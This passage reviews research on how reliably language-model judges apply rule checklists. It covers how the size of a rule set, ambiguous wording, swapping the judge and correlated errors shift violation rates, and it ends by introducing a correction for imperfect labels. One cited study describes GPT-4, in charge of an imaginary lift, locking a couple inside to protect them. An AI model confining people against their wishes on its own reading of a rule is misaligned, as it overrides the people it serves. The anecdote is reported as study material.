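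In one exchange, an exhausted parent asked whether melatonin was safe for a 10-year-old, and wanted a yes or no without a lecture about consulting doctors. The chatbot called melatonin generally safe for short-term use, gave a dose range, and said it would probably try melatonin for a few weeks. When Claude Haiku 5.5 was given only the rule against regulated advice, it reported a violation on the grounds that the reply combined specific doses with a personal recommendation. When it was given all 57 rules, it described the lack of a suggestion to ask a paediatrician as a minor concern and reported no violations.

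In another exchange, a "buzzed" passenger asked whether to take over driving from a much drunker husband, and the chatbot told them to do so immediately. When GPT-OSS-120B was asked only about the rule against encouraging illicit behaviour, it reasoned at length that the passenger might also be over the legal limit, and flagged the reply. When it was given the full set of rules, it wrote only a brief remark on that rule, saying that the reply encouraged safe behaviour.

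Liao and colleagues also compared the overall verdicts. They code "yes" as 1, "unsure" as 1/2 and "no" as 0, and treat a violation of any rule as a violation of the whole set. A judge is then inconsistent on an exchange if:

overall verdict on the full set ≠ highest of the separate verdicts

The judges were inconsistent on roughly 10% to 30% of exchanges when given two randomly chosen rules, and on 40% to 80% when given all 57. When they had to give a verdict on every rule first, their overall verdicts almost always matched the highest of those 57 verdicts. They were therefore combining the verdicts correctly, and the difference came from how they had judged the individual rules.

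### How much of the gap comes from accumulated errors

Asking a judge 57 separate questions about a reply gives it 57 chances to wrongly flag a violation. If a reply breaks no rule and each call independently has a 1% chance of wrongly flagging it, the chance of at least one flag is 1 − 0.99⁵⁷, or about 44%.

| Number of rules | Clean replies with at least one flag, at 1% false alarms per rule | At 2% per rule |
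|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2% | 4% |
| 10 | 10% | 18% |
| 57 | 44% | 68% |

If the same judge correctly passed all of these replies when it saw the full set of rules, it would still count as inconsistent on 44% of them. A single "unsure" among the 57 separate answers has a similar effect, because it raises the highest verdict from 0 to 1/2. Any judge with a small error rate would therefore show part of the rise in inconsistency, and that part isn't evidence that judges interpret rules worse in larger sets.

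However, accumulated false alarms do not explain the whole curve. To produce 10% inconsistency with two rules, the false alarm rate would have to be about 5% per rule, and at that rate 57 independent calls would flag 95% of clean replies. No judge was inconsistent that often. Either the flags from the separate calls cluster on the same exchanges, or the overall verdicts catch many of the same violations.

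Accumulated errors cannot explain the shifts on individual rules, because that comparison uses one verdict from each procedure on the same rule. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of clean replies under both procedures, the errors raise both violation rates equally. Random variation between runs can separate the two rates slightly, but the significance tests account for that. A systematic difference means that the larger request changed how the judge applied the rule.

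The experiment does not show why the larger request made the judge more lenient. The judge may have interpreted each rule in light of the other 56, or it may have reasoned less about each one because it had 57 answers to produce. Gemma-4-31B's reasoning about the full set averaged about 1,600 tokens (words or word fragments), or about 28 per rule.

The experiment also does not show which procedure is correct. If a judge flags a rule in 12% of replies when given the rule alone and in 5% when given the full set, the true rate could be 12%, 5% or some other figure. Liao and colleagues have no reference labels, and they point out that the Model Spec does not come with correct answers.

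There is a good case for reading rules together. Courts follow a "whole-text canon", interpreting each provision in light of the entire document. A three-sentence reply might violate "Be thorough but efficient" when that rule is read alone, but be a fair compromise when the judge has also read "Be concise and conversational". The case is much weaker for a flat prohibition, such as the rule against encouraging self-harm, because a rule about tone should not soften it.

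But a judge that sees only one rule can be too strict. In a third exchange, a user who felt that nothing was real asked for proof of being human. One of the chatbot's suggestions was to trigger the gag reflex by lightly touching the back of the throat with a toothbrush handle. When Gemma was asked only whether the reply failed to prevent imminent harm, its reasoning switched between answers and cited the reply's advice to see a doctor. It finally leaned towards "yes", partly on the assumption that most safety benchmarks would flag the suggestion. When given the full set of rules, Gemma found no violation, though a sensible annotator could give either answer.

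Liao and colleagues cite one result from RubricEval, a benchmark for judges of instruction following, in which separate calls gave better results than joint ones. This is useful evidence for self-contained criteria, where a judge should be able to ignore the rest of the checklist. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) defines an ideal judge as one whose verdict on a criterion stays the same whichever other criteria accompany it. The definition is less suitable for rules that refer to or take priority over each other. Liao and colleagues recognised this and, even in their separate calls, included any rules that the target rule mentioned.

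Evaluators usually justify separate calls by citing the risk of halo effects. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), for example, makes one criterion per call its main procedure, citing decades of research on halo effects in human rating. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) suggests that models are no more prone to halo effects than people. It compared judges with two human raters on two sets of essays, measuring how far each grader's scores for different traits still moved together after accounting for the essay's overall quality and the grader's severity. On one set, the median for the judges was 0.19, against 0.36 and 0.47 for the human raters. On the other, it was 0.37, against 0.53 and 0.59. No judge showed a stronger halo effect than the more halo-prone human rater. However, these were graded scores, and the human figures changed so much with the method of calculation that the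 study warns against comparing them with figures from elsewhere.

Asking about every principle in one call, as Ghate and colleagues did for *RoleFUZZER*, may give lower violation rates than asking about each principle separately, even with the same judge and wording, so rates from the two methods are not comparable.

### Making the two procedures agree

Liao and colleagues first tried changing the prompt. In the simplest version, they asked the judges only whether the reply violated any rule in the set. Olmo-3-32B and GPT-OSS-120B usually went through the rules one by one but sometimes focused on one and skipped the rest. Gemma concentrated on the rules that seemed most likely to have been violated. Muse Glimmer seemed to pick rules at random.

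Requiring a verdict on every rule reduced inconsistency for Olmo, GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-5.6 Luna, but increased it for Muse Glimmer and Claude Haiku 5.5. A more thorough prompt therefore doesn't reliably reduce inconsistency, and an evaluator has to test it on the judge they plan to use.

Telling judges which rules take priority also had mixed results. The original Model Spec assigns each rule one of five levels of authority. Giving judges these levels reduced inconsistency for three of them, increased it for two and made no clear difference for one. Liao and colleagues then counted only missed violations of the 20 top-level rules, which are meant to be absolute, and overall verdicts of "violation" that no separate verdict supported. Every judge was still inconsistent on at least 20% of exchanges. The lower rates could be mostly accumulated error, because 20 separate calls with a 1% false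 alarm rate would flag 18% of clean replies.

Training had a larger effect. Liao and colleagues used GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that samples several answers and reinforces those with higher rewards. They rewarded Gemma when its overall verdict matched the one implied by the original model's separate verdicts. On new exchanges, inconsistency fell from 70.9% to 37.5%. Training changed 3.7% of the model's verdicts on individual rules but 36.4% of its overall verdicts. Its reasoning about the full set of rules grew from about 1,600 to 2,200 tokens, which fits the idea that judges had been giving each rule too little attention.

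This made the judge more consistent, but not necessarily more accurate, because any false alarms in the separate verdicts became part of the training target. Liao and colleagues say that training the judge to make its separate verdicts match the overall ones would be equally valid, and that developers should make the choice openly.

Their last method kept the same judge and rewrote the rules. In a program called RuleForge, one model revises the rules while another searches for exchanges on which the rules are still ambiguous. The scoring penalises revisions that depart from the original intent. The researchers ran the program ten times and kept the two rulesets with the highest training reward. On 500 new exchanges, these rulesets made Gemma consistent on 17.8% and 21.4% of exchanges where it had been inconsistent before, and introduced new inconsistencies on only 4.0%.

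Both revised rulesets contained explicit priorities and exemptions. An exemption leaves fewer ways to break a rule, which can itself raise consistency, so part of the improvement might come from permitting things that the original rules forbade. Liao and colleagues recommend that people check every ruleset RuleForge produces, which is sensible when the same model revises the rules, finds the hard cases and judges the outcome.

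### Ambiguous rules and panels of interpreters

RuleForge builds on an earlier project on single rules. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) argue in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* that a written rule often supports several reasonable interpretations, and that a model picks one without saying so. They put GPT-4 in charge of an imaginary lift under Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to let a human come to harm. A couple who had not heard about a deadly virus outbreak and a lockdown asked to go to the lobby. GPT-4 locked them in to keep them safe, but later released them on the grounds that confinement was doing more harm than good. "Harm" covered infection in the first decision and imprisonment in the second.

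To measure ambiguity, He and colleagues collect labels from a panel of "reasonable interpreters" and calculate the entropy of the answers. If a share p of the panel finds a violation and the rest do not, the entropy in bits is:

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

For a panel split 50–50, the entropy is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1 bit, the maximum for two answers. For a 90–10 split, it is 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322 = 0.47 bits, and for a unanimous panel it is 0. Two interpreters drawn at random (with replacement) would disagree 50% of the time in the 50–50 split and 18% of the time in the 90–10 split. Entropy falls proportionally less than this rate of disagreement, so it gives a small minority relatively more weight. Entropy is the same whether the 90% found a violation or found none, so it doesn't measure the violation rate.

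The panel can be a single model with different instructions. For RuleForge, Liao and colleagues followed He and colleagues and gave Gemma twelve interpretive strategies from legal theory. A textualist goes by the words' ordinary meaning, while a purposivist asks what the rule was supposed to achieve. On the lighthouse story, a textualist could excuse "you have a rare gift" because polite people say such things to beginners. A purposivist could flag it because the principle exists to prevent inflated praise. A panel like this is easy to set up, but all twelve interpreters share one model's blind spots, so zero entropy may only mean that they all misread the rule.

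He et al. tested two remedies on 5,000 scenarios from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. In the first, they rewrote ambiguous rules, as a government agency turns a vague statute into detailed regulations. In the second, they kept the rules unchanged and told the judge which interpretive method to use. Both remedies significantly reduced the entropy of the panel's judgments.

A written ruling on praise for unseen work would settle the lighthouse case for any reader, including human annotators and the public, but it would not help with praise for a finished story. An instruction to follow the rule's purpose also covers cases that nobody foresaw, but if an evaluator publishes the criterion without that instruction, readers see only part of the question the judge was given.

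Low entropy, like agreement between annotators, doesn't show that the interpreters read the rule as intended. A program that minimises ambiguity therefore also needs a penalty for changing the rule's intent, and the quality of that penalty matters a lot.

He et al. do not think all ambiguity is a mistake. Lawmakers sometimes choose broad standards so that a law can adapt to new circumstances, and this works because appeal courts correct bad interpretations. Model training has no equivalent of these courts, but a checklist evaluation can provide a modest one if a person reviews the texts on which the panel splits and adds a ruling to the annotators' guide.

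### Repeating the same question

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it can give different labels to identical requests. A setting called temperature controls this randomness, and at 0 the model almost always picks the most likely word. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) cites earlier studies in which judges repeated their verdicts more than 95% of the time at temperature 0 but as little as 70% at temperature 1.

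Any experiment that changes the question needs a baseline for how often the judge changes its labels when it gets the same request twice. If that rate is 10%, a 12% change after rewording is mostly noise. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* sent a random tenth of its whole-checklist requests a second time to measure this rate.

Repeatable labels can still be wrong. Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges on pairwise comparisons at temperature 0, and measured repeatability and position bias for 16 of them. When every pair appears in both orders, an unbiased judge picks each position 50% of the time. Qwen 3 8B had the highest test-retest reliability, at 0.992, but its share of wins for one position was about 19 percentage points away from 50%. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a reliability of 0.988 and was 12.5 points away from 50%. Where the benchmark had objectively correct answers, Qwen's kappa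 with those answers was only 0.29.

The same thing can happen with yes-or-no labels, since a judge that never finds a violation repeats itself perfectly.

In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) found the same pattern with scores from 0 to 100. Two small judges each scored 300 answers from GPT-2, a very weak model by current standards, three times. LLaMA-3-8B gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of the answers, and Qwen2.5-7B did so for 92.3%. Their correlations with the average score from nine people were only 0.28 and 0.34. The people agreed closely with one another, with an average correlation of 0.97, so noise in the human scores can't explain the judges' low correlations. LLaMA also scored the answers 23 points too high on average. Larger judges would probably match human scores more closely, but high repeatability would not be evidence of that.

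Running a judge several times and taking the majority makes its labels more stable. Whether it makes them more accurate depends on which answer the judge favours:

| Chance that one run flags the text | Chance that two runs agree | Chance that a majority of five runs flags it |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 58% | 84% |
| 95% | 90.5% | 99.9% |

If the judge flags a text 70% of the time, taking the majority vote of five runs raises the chance of a flag to 84%. This makes a correct label more likely if the text violates the criterion, but a false alarm more likely if the text is clean. Repetition therefore reduces random errors but makes consistent misreadings even more consistent. In a checklist evaluation, it is mainly useful for finding texts that the judge labels inconsistently, which are good candidates for human review.

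### The order of criteria and answers

When a judge answers all criteria in one call, each verdict becomes part of the text it reads before answering the next, so the order of the criteria may affect the results. Using a separate call for each criterion avoids this problem. Liao and colleagues shuffled the rules in their experiment on ruleset size, which prevents a single unlucky order from producing the trend but doesn't measure how much order matters. To measure that, an evaluator could rotate the checklist so that each criterion appears equally often near the beginning, middle and end, then compare its violation rate across the three positions.

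The order of the possible answers can also matter. Rao and Callison-Burch tested this directly by having three judges label 80 synthetic chatbot conversations on six criteria, with and without shuffling the answer options. Fixing the order lowered accuracy by 0.4 percentage points for Gemini 3 Flash and 4.3 for GPT-5.4-nano, but raised it by 4.6 for LLaMA-3.1-8B. Each judge made 480 decisions, so the two larger differences amount to about 21 and 22 labels. The researchers ran each version only once, and some of these labels might have changed on a second run even with the same setup. The results justify shuffling the options as a precaution, but do not show that it improves accuracy.

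### The same rule as a fault or a merit

A judge that understands a criterion should answer "yes" to exactly one of two opposite questions, such as whether a reply flatters and whether it avoids flattery. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested this on 1,000 HealthBench conversations, using Mistral-7B, a small model, to reverse the meaning of the criterion while keeping the conversation and reply the same. The verdict changed between the original and reversed criterion in only 16.8% of pairs with Gemma replies and 32.2% of pairs with LLaMA replies.

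The study treats every unchanged verdict as a failure of the judge, which is fair only if each new criterion was the exact negation of the old one. A balanced reply, for example, neither praises too much nor criticises too much, so a judge would be right to answer "no" to both criteria. The researchers checked the pairs by hand, but only qualitatively. The low rates are still a strong warning that the judge may have been reacting to the reply's general quality instead of the criterion, but they are a poor estimate of how often that happened.

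Evaluators can run a simpler version of the test on their own checklist. Suppose a judge flags 30 of 100 replies when asked whether each one flatters, but answers "no" for 45 when asked whether each is free of flattery. Its answers must conflict on at least 15 replies. Comparing the answers reply by reply would also reveal contradictions that cancel out in the totals.

Some of the confusion comes from the answer labels. In HealthBench-style grading, the judge decides whether a reply "meets" a criterion, and when the criterion describes a fault, "met" means the reply has that fault. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) includes a warning in its judge prompt that a good response should get "false" on an undesirable criterion. *LexRubric* (2026), a legal benchmark, has several paragraphs on the same point. It adds that a fault criterion may mention what a good answer would include,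 but only to explain the fault, and that the judge should still look only for the fault. These warnings show that the developers expected mistakes, but not how common the mistakes were. Asking "Does the reply flatter the user?" and recording "yes" or "no" makes most of the explanation unnecessary.

The same rule can also be written with a condition or an exception. *Same Rule, Different Verdicts* (2026) describes a useful way to test these wordings, using 12 criteria for replies in support conversations. Each criterion appears as a requirement, as a negated sentence with the same meaning, as a requirement with a condition, and as a requirement followed by an exception. A condition might be "if the client has not asked for advice", and the matching exception would be that the rule does not apply if the client has asked. Each version is in both Korean and English, which makes 96 items.

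These last two versions have the same meaning, but they may lead to different labels when the client has asked for advice. The judge can answer "met", "violated" or "not applicable", and an exception that says the rule "does not apply" nearly repeats the third answer. The violation rate would be the same for both wordings if the evaluator counts "not applicable" as clean, but would differ if the evaluator drops those texts. Claude drafted all the items, and nobody reviewed them before data collection. Two models translated them back to check that the Korean and English matched, but this does not confirm that the four versions within each language are equivalent.

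### Yes-or-no answers and graded scales

A judge could rate flattery from 0 to 5 instead of answering yes or no. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that the range of the scale affects how closely models agree with people. Twelve graduate students and six models scored the same 150 texts on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. The researchers compared the students' average with the models' average using the intraclass correlation. It is 1 when two sets of scores are identical and falls when they rank texts differently or when one side scores higher throughout.

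The correlation was 0.853 for 0–5, 0.840 for 0–100 and 0.805 for 0–10. Li and colleagues therefore favour 0–5, although they note that the best scale varied by task. The 0–10 scale did best on open-ended questions, and 0–100 did best on judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. The overall lead of 0–5 over 0–100 is small, and in a check with Gemini at different temperatures it ranged from slightly below zero to 0.084.

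The experiment doesn't settle whether a 0–5 scale is better than yes or no, because it had no yes-or-no condition. Its results can't simply be extended to two labels either, because Li and colleagues allowed fractional scores on every scale. They tested the effect of changing the scale's endpoints, not the effect of having fewer categories.

Rao and Callison-Burch included both yes-or-no and graded criteria in their synthetic conversations. Gemini 3 Flash matched the reference label on 87% of conversations for factual accuracy, the only yes-or-no criterion. On four graded criteria, such as helpfulness and naturalness, it matched exactly on 38% to 58% and was within one step on 85% to 93%. The difference in exact matches may come from the subject rather than the type of label, since checking facts is a different task from rating naturalness. An exact match is also easier when there are fewer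 options. Kappa was 0.72 for naturalness and 0.64 for factual accuracy, but these values are not directly comparable because the version used for graded criteria gave partial credit for near misses.

If a judge gives grades, the evaluator can correct a consistent bias by moving the cut-off, whereas a judge that answers only yes or no would need a new prompt. Suppose annotators count flattery of 3 or more out of 5 as a violation, and the judge consistently scores one point lower than they do. With the same cut-off, the judge would miss every text that the annotators gave a 3. Lowering the judge's cut-off to 2 would fix this. However, choosing the cut-off requires texts with reference labels, and a judge whose scores correlate highly with people's may still be half a point off on every text and mislabel many of the borderline cases that determine the violation rate.

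A fair comparison would give the same judge the same texts and criterion in both formats. The evaluator would use one set of labelled texts to choose the cut-off for the grades, and another to compare the sensitivity and specificity of the two formats.

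## What happens when a benchmark changes its judge

A benchmark's developers can send the stored replies and criteria to a second judge and compare the two sets of labels. The comparison shows which of the benchmark's results depend on the choice of judge. It needs no reference labels, but without them it can't show which judge is right.

Huang and colleagues did this for the whole of EUDAIMONIA. Their main judge, Claude Opus 4.6, had labelled 91,263 combinations of message, criterion and reply. They gave these to GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with the same instructions, and compared the three judges' labels on the 89,866 combinations that all of them could score. The replies came from the benchmark's 26 models and from three further versions of Claude Opus 4.6 with different reasoning budgets, so each judge produced a ranking of 29 entries. The table shows the violation rates for some of these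 entries, and its last row gives averages calculated from all 29 published rates.

| Entry | Judge: Gemini 3.1 Pro | Judge: Claude Opus 4.6 | Judge: GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.7 | 16.2% | 13.6% | 18.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 19.2% | 19.5% | 26.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 30.5% | 30.7% | 42.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 30.1% | 33.1% | 44.9% |
| Grok-4.3 | 38.4% | 37.8% | 46.8% |
| GPT-4o | 35.5% | 40.2% | 44.3% |
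| Grok-3 | 62.5% | 67.9% | 70.6% |
| Average of all 29 | 42.0% | 46.0% | 52.9% |

Changing the judge barely affected the rankings but changed the violation rates a lot. Spearman's correlation was at least 0.96 for every pair of judges, and all three ranked Grok-4.7 first, GPT-6 Astra second and Grok-3 last. GPT-5.4 found more violations than Claude for all 29 entries, by 2.1 to 12.8 percentage points, while Gemini found fewer than Claude for 24 of them, by up to 10.8 points. The widest gap between any two judges was 14.8 points, for the entry Gemini 3.8 Flash.

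Claude and Gemini gave individual replies the same label 86.4% of the time (kappa 0.72), compared with 78.0% for Claude and GPT-5.4 (0.56) and 74.3% for GPT-5.4 and Gemini (0.49). GPT-5.4's average flag rate was only 7 points above Claude's, yet the two disagreed on 22% of labels. This means GPT-5.4 flagged about 14.5% of the replies when Claude did not, and the reverse was true for about 7.5%. GPT-5.4 passed thousands of replies that Claude flagged, so it is not simply a stricter version of Claude.

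### Why the order holds when the rates move

Suppose a lenient judge finds violation rates of 20%, 30% and 50% for three models. A strict judge flags everything the lenient judge flagged, plus a fifth of the remaining replies from each model. Its rates are 36%, 44% and 60%. Every rate is at least 10 points higher, but the models rank in the same order. The order would also stay the same for any other share below 100%, as long as that share was the same for each model.

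Two models swap ranks if changing the judge affects their rates differently enough to reverse the gap between them. Under Claude, Grok-4.3 is 2.4 points better than GPT-4o. Switching to GPT-5.4 adds 9.0 points to Grok-4.3's rate and only 4.1 to GPT-4o's. Lower rates are better, so GPT-4o is then 2.5 points ahead. It is also ahead under Gemini, by 2.9 points. Larger leads can shrink without disappearing. Claude Opus 4.6 leads GPT-4o by 9.5 points when it is its own judge, by 5.0 under Gemini and by 1.6 under GPT-5.4.

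A rank correlation of 0.96 between judges is easier to reach when the entries fall into two well-separated groups, as they do here. With Claude as the judge, 14 of the 29 entries have violation rates of 44.1% or less, and the other 15 have rates of 54.9% or more. All three judges put the same entries in each group. If two judges agreed on the groups but ordered the entries within each at random, their expected correlation would be 0.75. Within the groups, the published rates give correlations of 0.83 to 0.93. These still show good agreement, but they are more relevant than 0.96 to someone choosing between two decent models, whose rates may be close. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, ten entries fall within a range of 5.6 percentage points.

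### How one criterion can change the overall rate

GPT-5.4 is a stricter judge than Claude on average, and most of the gap comes from engagement hooks, the criterion about tactics that prolong a conversation. GPT-5.4 flagged 79.3% of the replies checked for them, and Claude flagged 49.3%. These checks make up 16.2% of the benchmark, so the 30-point difference adds about 4.9 points to GPT-5.4's overall rate.

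Huang and colleagues tuned the criteria to Claude, not to GPT-5.4, so GPT-5.4 may apply "engagement hook" more broadly than they meant. If they had tuned the criteria to GPT-5.4 instead, the wording would be different and Claude might look like the outlier. The swap therefore measures how well these criteria transfer to other judges more than how strict the judges are in general.

Findings about a single criterion depend more on the choice of judge than the ranking does. For example, the benchmark's conclusion that newer models have improved least at disclosing that they are AI holds when Claude or Gemini is the judge, but not when GPT-5.4 is. GPT-5.4's kappa with the other two judges on that criterion is only 0.42 and 0.36.

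Comparisons within one judge's labels change less when the judge is replaced. In a separate experiment, Huang and colleagues continued 270 conversations for three more exchanges with a simulated user, to see whether a violation in the first reply predicts later ones. With Claude as the judge, 81.6% of the violations in the first reply recurred, while 47.1% of the checks with no violation in the first reply were violated later, a ratio of 1.73. The ratio was 1.92 with either GPT-5.4 or Gemini as the judge. A stricter judge raises both percentages, so much of the effect of strictness cancels out in the ratio.

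### Whether Claude is lenient towards Claude

Violation rates are lower with Claude as the judge than with GPT-5.4 for every entry, but the gap is 5.6 points larger for the seven Anthropic entries than for the other 22. Compared with Gemini, Claude is 4.3 points more lenient towards the Anthropic entries than towards the others. At first sight, this looks like a same-family effect large enough to change rankings in the middle of the table.

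Huang and colleagues discount most of the apparent effect of model family because the raw comparison mixes it with the effect of having a low violation rate. Six of the seven Anthropic entries are versions of Claude Opus with low violation rates, whereas many of the other 22 entries have high ones. As judges, Claude and Gemini agree to within 3 points on every model that violates fewer than 40% of checks, whichever company made it. They differ by 4 to 11 points on all the rest, including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.

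The published rates can be used for a fairer comparison, between the six Opus entries and the six other entries below 40%. Claude's extra leniency towards Opus then shrinks to 0.3 points relative to Gemini. Relative to GPT-5.4 it is still about 4 points, which Huang and colleagues acknowledge. But Gemini, which is from a different model family than Opus, is also about 4 points more lenient towards Opus than GPT-5.4 after the same adjustment. GPT-5.4 may be unusually harsh on Opus, perhaps because it interprets engagement hooks broadly. Claude and Gemini could also both be missing the same faults in Opus's writing. Human labels on the disputed Opus replies would help decide between these explanations more than a fourth judge, which probably wouldn't help.

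### Judge swaps on other benchmarks

In *BMMS*, Rhodes and Singer (2026) turn the rules in published policies into test prompts and ask a judge whether each reply complies. They rescored stored replies from seven models, replacing their main judge, Claude Opus 4.5, with Gemini 3.7 Flash and then with GPT-5.4. Gemini was the most lenient on average, GPT-5.4 the strictest, and Claude in between. This is the same order as in EUDAIMONIA, although GPT-5.4 was the only judge used in both studies.

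The ranking was again stable. Each new judge reversed only one pair of models relative to Claude, and that pair was 0.02 apart on a scale from 0 to 1. But one model's score varied by 0.22 across the three judges. On 40 prompts testing the strictest rules in OpenAI's Model Spec, GPT-4o's violation rate was 22.5% (9 replies) under Gemini, 35.0% (14) under Claude and 42.5% (17) under GPT-5.4. The judges scored the same replies, so chance variation in the choice of prompts can't explain these differences. It does add uncertainty to each rate, and even with Claude as the only judge, the 95% interval around 35.0% runs from about 22% to 50%.

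Rhodes and Singer had set a rule that a reported score should move by less than 0.05 when the judge changes. Most of their models' absolute scores failed this test. They acknowledge this, base their claims on the ranking and advise quoting each score with its range across judges. Their data also show that a judge doesn't always favour models from its own family. The Gemini judge raised the scores of six models and lowered the score of the seventh, Gemini 2.5 Flash.

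Changing the judge can also reveal that a question is unclear. *BanglaShield* (Kabir, Tariquzzaman and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to label models' replies to offensive and harmful requests in Bangla. The judges agreed on whether the model had behaved correctly for 81.9% of 24,267 replies, with a kappa of 0.56. They agreed on whether it had "complied" for only 48.2%, close to the 50% expected from two coin flips. Kabir and colleagues explain that the judges applied the word differently to partial or redirecting replies. Sometimes a judge marked a reply as complied but gave it a compliance score of 0, which meant a refusal.

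The judges' instructions probably caused this. They define correct behaviour and each compliance score, but not "complied". They also call the judge a "safety-compliance judge", so it could reasonably count a safe refusal as complying with the safety policy. A third model settled 70.6% of the replies, so the benchmark's harmful-compliance rates depend heavily on that model's interpretation. Kabir and colleagues sensibly use correct behaviour as their main measure. A pilot with a few dozen replies and two judges would have revealed the problem.

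Long documents leave more room for different readings. For *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) wrote requests that force a model to trade one value against another. They gave Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the full OpenAI Model Spec and asked them whether each reply to these requests was compliant, non-compliant or ambiguous. Each pair of judges agreed about 70% of the time, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.42. Zhang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to different interpretations of the document, and use the disagreement to find passages that need clearer definitions or more examples.

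The failure rate depended heavily on the rule for combining these judges' verdicts. On the requests that divided OpenAI's models most, all five of the company's models failed 9.7% of the time if a failure required a majority of the judges, and 49.4% of the time if one judge's objection was enough.

### When judges agree with each other but not with people

On EUDAIMONIA's flattery criterion, the judges' kappas were 0.68 to 0.82 with each other but only 0.33 to 0.44 with people. If swapping judges were the only test, flattery would look like one of the benchmark's most dependable criteria. However, the samples were very different. The judges were compared with each other on roughly 17,000 replies from all 29 entries, and with people on 20 replies from six models. Those 20 replies may have been unusually hard to judge.

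The figures for those 20 replies contain a stronger clue. Only two sets of counts can produce the published percentages and kappas, and they are mirror images of each other:

| Replies flagged as flattery, out of 20 | First possibility | Second possibility |
|---|---|---|
| Two people, on average | 6 | 14 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 | 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 13 | 7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11 | 9 |

Either way, all of Claude's and GPT-5.4's disagreements with the annotators went in the same direction, as did 12 of Gemini's 14. Random errors would have gone both ways, so all three judges seem to draw the line between courtesy and flattery in a different place from these annotators. The first possibility, that the judges flag too much, fits with GPT-5.4 being the strictest judge across the benchmark and Gemini the most lenient, but this evidence rests on differences of a single reply.

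Judges may agree with each other more often than people do simply because they have less random error. If judges and people measure the same thing with some random error, the correlation between a judge and a person should be about the geometric mean of the judge–judge and person–person correlations. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark with graded scores, reports correlations of 0.83 between judges, 0.71 between people, and about 0.65 between a judge and a person. The judges were more consistent than the people, but they also measured something slightly different, since the geometric mean is 0.77. For flattery, the same calculation, treating kappa as a correlation, predicts about 0.75, but the observed average is 0.38.

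A ranking that stays the same when the judge changes is also less reassuring if the judges interpret the principles in the same way. If every judge counts warmth as flattery, a warm model will rank badly under all of them. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a study of human-rights cases, three judges ranked three experimental settings in the same order on every criterion. They also agreed with each other far more than the human annotators did. The study concludes that the judges were following a pattern that models share, and it warns against substituting them for people.

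### How many votes a panel is worth

On tasks with known answers, researchers can measure how much judges' errors overlap. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine judges on about 1,000 items. All nine were right on 290 items and all nine were wrong on 51, so when they were all right or all wrong, they were wrong 15% of the time. If their errors had been independent, all nine would have been wrong on less than one item. About half of the mistakes on those 51 items came from overusing the label "contradiction", which was correct for only 16.5% of the full set.

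The study summarises the overlap as an effective number of votes. Averaging k independent votes divides the variance of their errors by k. If the errors have an average correlation r, the variance is larger than that by a factor of 1 + (k − 1)r. The panel is then as precise as a smaller number of independent judges:

effective votes = k / [1 + (k − 1)r]

The nine judges had an average error correlation of 0.391, which gives 9 / 4.13 = 2.18 votes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a lower correlation, 0.206, among ten open-weight judges choosing the better of two answers, which makes them worth about 3.5. The formula also gives the value of other panels at these two correlations:

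| Judges on the panel | Correlation 0.206 | Correlation 0.391 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 2.7 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 3.5 | 2.2 |
| No limit | 4.9 | 2.6 |

At the higher correlation, going from three judges to ten adds the equivalent of half an independent vote. An evaluator with money for seven more judges would do better to spend it on human labels. But these correlations are averages over a whole dataset, and the correlation could be much higher for a criterion such as flattery than for one such as invented personal details.

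Choosing judges from different companies reduces shared errors less than one might hope. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found that model family, prompt style and training seed did not account for the shared errors. On one dataset, judges from the same family shared noticeably more errors, but all ten judges together were still worth only 3.36 independent votes. Choosing more accurate judges may even increase the overlap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions and found that more accurate models were more likely to pick the same wrong answer. Its measure doesn't work for violation labels, since two judges who are both wrong about a yes-or-no question always agree, but more accurate judges probably still tend to share errors.

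A panel of models can score below its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but when models failed, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. Some of the shortfall must come from the panel's weaker members. These models were also answering questions, not judging texts.

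On EUDAIMONIA, a majority vote of the three judges would often overrule GPT-5.4's broad reading of engagement hooks, because Claude and Gemini agree much better with each other on that criterion. It would do little about flattery, where all three judges share the same bias. Evaluators would miss that shared bias if they asked people to review only the replies on which the judges disagree. *JuryProbe* (2026), which studies panels that check facts without access to sources, looks for cases in which the judges are likely to miss the same false claim and checks those approvals against evidence. For a checklist, the nearest equivalent is to have people label a random sample of the unanimous verdicts, including the passes.

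## Estimating the true violation rate from imperfect labels

An evaluator can estimate how far a judge's violation rate is from the truth by having people label a sample of the replies, as long as those people apply the criterion correctly. A vote among several judges can't show this if the judges share a mistake. The evaluator uses the human labels to measure the judge's errors on the sample, then corrects the judge's violation rate for the full set. This doesn't correct the judge's labels on individual replies.

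### The Rogan-Gladen correction

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the standard correction in 1978, for medical screening tests. A judge's flags consist of the violations it catches and the clean texts it wrongly flags, so:

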